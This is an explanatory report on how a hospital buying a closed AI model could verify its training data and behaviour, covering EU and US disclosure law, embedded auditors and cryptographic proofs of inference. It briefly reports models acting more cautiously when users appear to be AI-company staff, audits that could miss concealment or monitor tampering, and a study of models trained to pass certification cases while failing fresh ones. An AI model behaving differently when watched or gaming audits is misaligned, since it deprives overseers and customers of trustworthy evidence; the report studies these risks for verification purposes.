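The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, but it gives a regulator power to look further. Developers of general-purpose models must describe their training content in a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template has only three size bands for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Developers should list the most heavily scraped websites, but if a private dataset from a data broker or similar supplier is not publicly known, they need only describe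 it in general terms. If the developer bought the contractor's files, a truthful summary might therefore mention only text from commercial suppliers.

In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes the main websites it crawled by type, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the hospital could not use it to tell whether an update added new kinds of data.

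The threat of fines seems to have had some effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when the duty to publish a summary already applied to new models. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained the power to enforce that duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

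Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Act lets the regulator, business customers and the public see different information.

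| | The public | A business building the model into its own system | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A summary | The data's type and origin, and how the developer curated it | Also how the developer obtained and selected it, and checked it for bias |
| The developer's tests | No required disclosure | No general right to the results | Results and methods, for the most powerful models |
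| The model | Ordinary use | Ordinary use | Access for an evaluation, including to source code |

Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the hospital would not normally see what the AI Office received. An investigation could still help by forcing the developer to correct its summary or reduce a risk. But under the Act's preamble, the AI Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance, and the Act gives the hospital no right to have the Office search for 10,000 summaries.

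If the hospital is in the EU and builds its own drafting software around the model, it may qualify for the information in the middle column. The hospital should ask for this information, although the developer can still withhold trade secrets.

Stricter rules for high-risk AI systems would give buyers more information, including tested accuracy, performance for particular groups of people and, where appropriate, details of the training data. The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Drafting discharge summaries is not a listed use, so the hospital may get this information only if the software counts as a medical device.

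### Missing audits in New York City

New York City has more experience than California or the EU with letting companies decide for themselves whether a disclosure law applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices to applicants from 13.

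The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its tools meet that test. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that is hiding an audit or never commissioned one.

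Official enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city's complaints line also misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department agreed to improve its procedures.

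Requiring every employer to publish either an audit or a statement that it uses no such tool would have made the silence informative. The hospital should likewise insist that the developer give an explicit "no" where the answer is no.

### Inspection and secrecy in court

Courts can order much fuller disclosure than AB 2013 or the EU's public summary provides. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by authors, the parties set terms in September 2024 for inspecting the training data. The plaintiffs' representatives could examine it at OpenAI's office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not copy the data into them. These terms give nearly full access, but only to a few people, who must keep what they see confidential.

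Even so, searching the data is difficult. In the *New York Times* and *Daily News* suits against OpenAI, the publishers' experts had spent more than 150 hours searching it by November 2024. That month, OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' work on one of two machines. OpenAI recovered much of the work but not the original file names and folders, so the publishers' lawyers could not use it to show where the company had used the publishers' articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the publishers had requested.

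Developers may also give incomplete answers. In September 2026 Meta named only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer that the idea of the company using only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge had no independent list to check the answer against. But the copyright holders had a strong incentive to challenge an implausible answer and the judge could demand a better one, while nobody fills these roles when a company posts a summary on its website.

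Courts have also considered what decision-makers who use secret algorithms owe the people affected. Houston's school district used a statistical system from the software company SAS to rate teachers, and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its source code and method secret. The teachers could not recalculate their scores, so typing errors or software faults could have led to dismissals without anyone noticing. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. He added that the remedy was to stop using secret algorithms for such decisions, and that SAS could keep its secrets. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

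That reasoning rests on public bodies' constitutional duty to their employees, so it would not help a hospital choosing a supplier. But the hospital can apply the same remedy by refusing to use a model for any purpose where it cannot check the result.

European law gives individuals a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in understandable terms, how it had actually used the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

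The ruling prevents a company from treating trade secrecy as automatic grounds for refusing disclosure. However, it concerns decisions that a machine makes about a person, with legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably does not cover a draft that a doctor corrects and signs.

### Contents without reasons

Orr argues that even a detailed list of training data would not make developers accountable, because it shows what they included but not why they included it or how anyone could contest the choice. Nobody outside the companies knows, for example, how their web crawlers choose which pages to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages from English-language institutions. Developers usually write the documentation afterwards, as a tidy sequence of steps that leaves out improvised decisions and rejected alternatives.

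This objection matters most to people who want to change how developers build models. Interpreters at the hospital might want to know why a quality filter removed notes in simple or imperfect English, so that they could argue for a different one. The hospital's fourth question is narrower, and a reliable "no" about the contractor's files would answer it without any reasons.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal why a developer chose its data, because the parties must hand over relevant correspondence as well as data. In one suit against Meta, authors obtained internal messages in which employees discussed whether to use LibGen, a collection of pirated books. No training-data summary published under AB 2013 contains anything comparable.

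### What the hospital can demand

The law gives the hospital little of what it needs. In California or the EU, it can read a general summary and report a missing one to the authorities. To learn about the exam questions and patient records, it has to negotiate. It could ask the developer to agree to the following terms:

- The developer states in writing whether it ever received data from the named contractor, directly or through a broker.
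- It searches all its training data for the 1,000 exam questions and the 10,000 summaries, and reports the method and the number of matches.
- It reports its exam score with and without the matching questions.
- It repeats the search whenever it adds training data for an update.
- If any of these statements is false, the hospital can end the contract and recover the cost of notifying patients.

Sending the developer 10,000 patient records for the search would create a new privacy risk, so the hospital could send hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a passage. If the passage is long and unpredictable, it is very hard to work out from the hash. The developer would hash its own data the same way and look for matches. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this method would miss a summary if someone had altered its dates or names.

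The hospital can also test how well the search works by adding the hashes of 100 well-known passages that the developer almost certainly collected from the web, and of 100 that the hospital's own staff wrote that week. If the search found only 60 of the well-known passages, it would be missing about 40% of such matches, and a report that it found no patient records would be less reassuring. A dishonest developer could still answer correctly about the test passages and lie about the summaries.

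The hospital's main problem is its weak bargaining power. At the prices assumed earlier, it would pay the developer about $480 a year, which would not cover an hour or two of a lawyer's time. Five hundred similar hospitals would together pay about $240,000 a year, so the hospital should negotiate through a purchasing group or a records-software company that already buys from the developer on a larger scale.

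The hospital has a stronger claim against the billing contractor. US and EU privacy laws require a contractor that handles a hospital's patient records to accept contractual limits on how it uses them, and the hospital may also have a right to inspect the contractor's compliance. If the contractor refuses to cooperate, the hospital could sue it and, in the United States, ask the court to subpoena any invoices and licences from the AI developer. That would be slow and expensive, but the documents could show who sold the summaries and on what terms.

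## Relying on auditors whom the developer admits

Even if the developer accepted the hospital's contract terms, it would be searching its own training data and reporting on itself. It could instead let an outside auditor run the search. The auditor would see the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish a report, which customers would rely on without seeing the evidence. Unlike the EU's AI Office, such an auditor has no legal power to demand anything, so the developer decides whom to admit and what they may see.

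### The case for confidential audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage, has made the fullest case for this arrangement. The paper it co-wrote, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), accepts that developers have good reasons to keep many details confidential, and notes that outsiders would need expert help to interpret many of them anyway. Companies in other industries already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms.

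An admitted auditor can also see what customers can't, such as incident reports, records of how managers decided to release a model, and versions of the model without its safety filters. This access helps prevent a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which the auditor examines a company's safest product and overlooks a riskier one. If the hospital's developer showed an auditor only its consumer chatbot, the report could be accurate but contain little information about the service the hospital buys.

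The third advantage is that customers can share the cost of one audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If 500 hospitals each commissioned a basic audit of the same model, they would spend at least $150 million in total. A single $1 million audit shared among 10,000 business customers would cost each of them $100.

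Some of the paper's authors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind and would gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audited" model may have been queried for three weeks or monitored for several years, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

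| Level | Time | Main evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; statements from the company | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; part of the training data; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
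| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; the training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests to check that the company ran them as described, and compares the audited model with the one customers receive. An auditor at either level may catch honest mistakes but is unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive.

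In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They thought level 2 could follow by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027, if companies and funders invested enough. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

They also want each audit report to specify the version, safety settings and type of service it covers, and its conclusions to lapse when any of these changes materially. But auditors have not agreed on how large a change has to be before they must reassess the system.

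### The promises of autumn 2026

Developers were choosing their auditors well before they made any general promise. On 9 September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The same day, Anthropic offered "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

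Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but embedded evaluators have only the company's permission, not a regulator's authority. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

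Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said they should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Anthropic reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It said it could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

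On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that test AI systems, replied with an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not tie their payment to their findings.
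- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- The developer does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even if they reach them.
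- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees.

The letter thus allowed some redaction, and the dispute was then over how much. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. That month, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

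Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One described proposals to have company staff watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Stan's summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), states that the companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

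Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But Stan reports that Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve the work of firms that are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts. These replies are better evidence than the anonymous accounts, and Anthropic's confirms that it can block some reports. Firms new to its models are also the most likely to depend on its goodwill.

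OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but argued that they lacked the employee-level access Altman had promised.

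### The White House commitments

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that set no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

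Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A hospital choosing a model in January might learn who the auditor is but should not expect a report.

The government has been secretive about its own testing too. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.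 If a developer tells the hospital that its model has been through government testing, the hospital cannot look up what the test required.

Government testers may also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were reporting informally to a White House office.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations and found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels. The public knows more than before about how people use AI, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Confidential audits could widen this gap if developers treat them as a reason to publish less. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum says such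 audits should complement public transparency.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account. Much depends on how the audit system is designed, including who selects the auditors, who pays them and who checks their work.

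Financial audit is the usual model for AI audits, but companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, which can create conflicts of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can bar them from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

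AI auditors would still be in a weaker position than accountants. Accountants check a company's figures against detailed rules, but there are no generally accepted criteria for auditing a leading AI model. AI auditors also have few potential clients. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, at equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each.

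Who pays an auditor can greatly affect what the auditor reports, as a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Factories there used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Auditors whom an AI developer admits have the same conflict of interest, although assessing a language model is harder than measuring smoke.

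According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the law to require leading developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and to create a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies cannot choose a lenient one. For now, Anthropic is paying for an evaluation by Faculty, which it chose itself. The White House commitments also leave each company to hire its own auditor.

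A fixed fee does not remove the pressure, because an evaluator may want the developer to invite it back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, cannot address this pressure. He also finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he traced links between the Forum's members, the AI industry and a small circle of charitable funders. His evidence shows that conflicts of interest could arise under the standard, but not that any evaluator has softened a finding.

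A subtler risk is that auditors who work inside the company will come to share its outlook. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors find it hard to criticise people they drink with on Fridays. But he says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them away from the staff would make them less effective. Rotating the auditors and making them wait before taking a job at the company would reduce the risk without cutting off their access to staff.

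### Redactions, short visits and absent users

The information a developer most wants to hide may be what a customer needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with evidence about a model's risks. Suppose an auditor discovers that the hospital's developer bought text from the billing contractor. The developer could call its list of suppliers a trade secret and remove this finding from the audit report, leaving the hospital's fourth question unanswered.

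Cuts that readers cannot see also make a clean report less valuable. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer used the contractor's files, and that an auditor would find them 90% of the time if it had. If the auditor always reported what it found, a report with no such finding would lower the hospital's suspicion to 1.1%. If the developer could silently remove one such finding in five, the remaining suspicion would be

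(0.1 × 0.28) ÷ (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9) ≈ 3.0%

where 0.28 is the chance that files in the training data go unreported. Marking every cut and giving the reason for it would solve much of this problem, since the hospital could then ask about the gap. Brundage and colleagues also suggest sending the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

Short visits limit what auditors can find and how long their findings stay relevant. If a developer updates its model every two months, the report from a six-week audit followed by a month of review could come out after customers have moved to the next version.

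Evaluators may also see slightly different behaviour from what customers see. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models adapt to the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator using a staff account should therefore repeat some tests through an ordinary customer's account.

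Users have no say in most of this. Under Brundage and colleagues' rules for procedural fairness, the company can correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions. Customers get no equivalent right, even though a hospital might know that the audited settings differ from those on its wards. An auditor could invite customers to report faults before the audit and ask questions after it, then publish its answers. This would cost little, and the auditor would have to protect only the customers' own confidential details.

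### How to read an audit report

Readers can learn a lot from a report's description of the audit before they reach its conclusions. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI is a useful example, although Transluce announced it only on 13 November and could not finish before late December. The last column of the table shows what the two organisations have disclosed in advance.

| What to check | What the report should say | The Transluce pilot |
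|---|---|---|
| Access | What the auditor could query, inspect and read, and whom it could interview | Staff work on site and review OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Time | How long the auditor had, and how many people worked on it | Six weeks |
| Version | Which model and settings it examined, and whether customers get the same ones | The subject is a set of tests, so the report should name the models they cover |
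| Methods | Which tests the auditor designed, and which company tests it repeated or only read about | Reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Editing | Who saw the draft, who could cut it, and where they did | OpenAI says it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose large cuts |
| Omissions | Which risks and products the auditor did not examine, and which requests the company refused | Medical accuracy and the sources of training data are outside the announced subject |

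Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for the public as well as the company. The pilot is about as long as a level 1 audit, but studying a company's internal tests is closer to level 2. If Transluce finds that the tests detect deception well, the hospital can put more trust in the results OpenAI publishes from them. That finding would not prove that OpenAI's models don't deceive people.

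Other evaluators may write reports that are easier to apply. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators publicly verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. The hospital could then check whether those claims include the one it cares about. But the principles concern models that covertly work against their developers, so the claims are unlikely to cover a missing allergy.

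### What a report could tell the hospital

An audit report is unlikely to answer the hospital's first two questions, because the auditor has not seen the hospital's notes and probably has not tested discharge summaries. The report could still help the hospital decide what to test itself, for example by showing that the model makes more mistakes with long documents or was trained on very little text in some languages.

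For the third question, a level 2 auditor could confirm that the model it examined matched the one customers were receiving during the audit. The hospital's own checks can't confirm this because they only compare the service with itself over time. A level 3 auditor could also monitor later updates. Neither auditor would identify which model wrote a particular draft, so the hospital would still have to mark its 100 random drafts each month.

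An admitted auditor could help most with the fourth question. With all the training data, the auditor could search for the 1,000 exam questions and the hashes of the 10,000 summaries, then publish two numbers that would reveal almost nothing about the developer's methods. Level 2 would probably not be enough, because it provides only part of the data and the summaries might be in the rest. The auditor would also have to check the developer's training records to make sure it had received all the data.

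On the fifth question, an auditor with the weights and training data could look for hidden behaviour in ways the hospital cannot. A clean result should lower the hospital's suspicion but not eliminate it.

Auditors answer only the questions within their scope, which the developer helps to set. They are likely to prioritize loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons over discharge summaries. The hospital's purchasing group should therefore ask for the training-data search before the developer signs its contract with the auditor.

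## Proofs that reveal neither data nor weights

When a developer decides which auditor gets access, customers have to trust that auditor. The developer can instead publish a mathematical proof that a statement about its model is true, without showing anyone the weights or training data. Anyone can check the proof, usually in less than a minute, and the result does not depend on who produced the proof. Producing such proofs used to be too slow for useful language models. By late 2026 it had become practical for statements about a model's answers, but not for statements about how the developer trained it.

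### Commitments

The developer first fixes which model its statements are about by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint, in place of the model. To make it, the developer combines the weights with a secret random number and calculates a hash, the kind of code that the hospital could send instead of its summaries. The hash may be 64 characters long even if the weights fill a terabyte. No known method would let the developer find different weights with the same hash, so it cannot later claim to have meant another model. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash.

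A developer can also use a commitment to a collection to prove whether a particular document is in it. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, forming a Merkle tree. With 10 billion documents this takes 34 rounds, so the developer can prove that a document is in the collection by giving the 34 hashes that link it to the published hash. If the developer first sorted the document hashes and proved that they were in order, it could also prove that a document was absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that the document's hash would fall between. This proof would take about two kilobytes for each of the hospital's summaries, but it would rule out only exact copies in the collection the developer committed to.

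### How a proof can hide its subject

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement is usually that the committed weights produce a certain output from a certain input.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that table *A* times table *B* gives table *C*. Repeating the multiplication would take a trillion steps if each table had 10,000 rows and columns. A checker can instead pick a list *r* of random numbers and test whether

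*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes about 300 million steps. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems work with remainders after division by a prime number *p*, so a wrong *C* passes this test with a probability of at most 1 in *p*. The developer must commit to the tables before it learns *r*, because otherwise it could choose a wrong *C* that passes.

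Practical systems use more elaborate checks based on the same idea. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2 billion and further steps that reduce the chance of accepting a false proof to about one in 10³¹. For steps other than multiplication, the developer proves that each input and its result appear together in a table of permitted pairs (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). To hide the weights, the developer works with commitments to the tables and masks its replies with random numbers.

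### One audit from start to finish

The developer could use these tools to prove its exam score and then link the hospital's drafts to the same model:

1. In January, the developer commits to its model and publishes the fingerprint.
2. An auditor then asks doctors to write 1,000 new exam questions, and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer publishes a score of 79%, with a proof that the committed model gave the answers and that 790 of them match the answer key.
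4. In March, the developer sends the hospital a discharge summary with a proof that the same committed model wrote it from the patient's notes.

South, Camuto and colleagues built an early working version of this procedure in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. In their design, the customer gets the answer at once and the proof later, and may ask for proofs of only some answers. Suppose the developer used a cheaper model for 5% of the hospital's drafts. If the hospital demanded proofs for 100 randomly chosen drafts each month, it would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one that the developer could not prove. Statistical comparisons of answers cannot tie a particular draft to a particular model.

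The developer must commit to the model before seeing the audit cases. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how a company could otherwise cheat. They trained simple classifiers to give correct answers on the audit cases and wrong ones on similar cases. In one attack, a model scored over 99% in the audit and less than 30% on fresh cases from the same source. The cryptography worked correctly, but the proof covered only the audit cases. The researchers reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

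They prove that drawing fresh random cases after the commitment prevents this. With 10,000 such cases, a model whose error rate is more than four percentage points above the limit has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. Each new audit needs new cases, because the developer has seen the old ones.

### The falling cost of proving an answer

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 weights. At that rate, a 600-token discharge summary would take 19 days. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof for a model of the same size in 14 seconds on a laptop. Systems designed for language models have made much larger gains. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM (2024), which proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes.

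Two systems from 2026 handle models that a hospital might use. Solberg's Sable uses one graphics card to prove a whole reply from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic built and tested on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick.

| System | What it proved | Number of weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | One token | 250,000 | 46 minutes |
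| zkLLM, 2024 | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| Sable, 2026 | A prompt and reply totalling 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 | The next token after a text of about 1,000 tokens | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 |

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A discharge summary with its notes is about 5,600 tokens, so a proof would cost roughly 9 cents, or $1,800 a year for all 20,000 summaries. That is nearly four times the assumed price of the closed service, but it is not a large sum for a hospital.

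However, Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is one year of the hospital's summaries. The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In this version, the most likely next token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, although the newer Qwen3 models lost less than two percentage points on general knowledge and mathematics tests. The hospital would therefore have to test the whole-number version itself.

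FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic measured it on texts of 1,024 tokens, much shorter than the hospital's notes. By default, it checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but doesn't detect whether someone has cut the reply short, so a summary missing its final paragraph, which listed the patient's allergies, could still come with a valid proof.

Other researchers save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and includes one run on a 70-billion-weight model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only some paths through the network. Committing to a 7-billion-weight model's calculation takes this method 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's work. But each proof reveals some of the weights, and checking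 only a sample gives a weaker guarantee.

### Proofs about training

The hospital can't answer its fourth question from a proved exam score, because the score doesn't connect the model to its training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make that connection for small models. The developer commits to its dataset, proves every step of training and commits to the resulting weights. An outsider can then ask a question about the data or the model, and the developer answers with another proof.

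One such question was whether a training set contained images similar to a copyright holder's. The developer's program reduces each image to a list of numbers describing its features, and the proof shows that none of the lists is too close to that of the protected work. For a set of about 1,000 flower photographs, the proof cost $108, or about 10 cents an image. A similar comparison of texts could catch a paraphrased summary that a search for exact matches would miss. At the same price per item, however, checking 10 billion documents would cost $1 billion.

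Proving the training itself is even less practical. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed up to 328 seconds to prove one training step on one image. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Abbaszadeh and colleagues' Kaizen, also from 2024, took about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Even at that rate, proving a million training steps for a language model would take 28 years. Proofs of fine-tuning are closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights in two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

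Another approach, proof-of-learning, takes less computation. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and a verifier repeats a few stretches of the training to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. The results never match exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which a forger can exploit. In 2023, Fang and colleagues demonstrated forgeries that took much less computation than earlier ones. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how training works.

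Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed stronger checks the same year. The developer has to commit in advance to the random choices it will use in training. The verifier also checks each saved copy of the model against the data that the record lists for that stage. The copy should fit that data especially well, because a model briefly does so just after training on it. These checks caught the forgeries known at the time. But the verifier needs the data and the saved weights, so the method is better suited to an auditor who has been given access by the developer than to a customer.

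Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model predicts texts that an auditor chooses after the commitment, without covering the training process. For a text of 512 tokens, they estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these figures by adding the times of separately measured parts and did not time a complete proof.

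Such a proof could give the hospital the loss on each of its old summaries. The hospital needs these losses for dataset inference, and a service that returns only text does not provide them. But the hospital would have to send the developer the records it wanted to protect, including the even-numbered ones that the contractor never had.

### Secure enclaves

Special hardware can keep both sides' files secret with much less computation. A secure enclave is a protected area where the processor encrypts everything a program holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. Before anyone sends in data, the chip hashes the software it is running and signs the result with a key derived from that secret, producing a signed statement called an attestation. A user checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software they have inspected.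 If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the user can send encrypted data to that program and no other.

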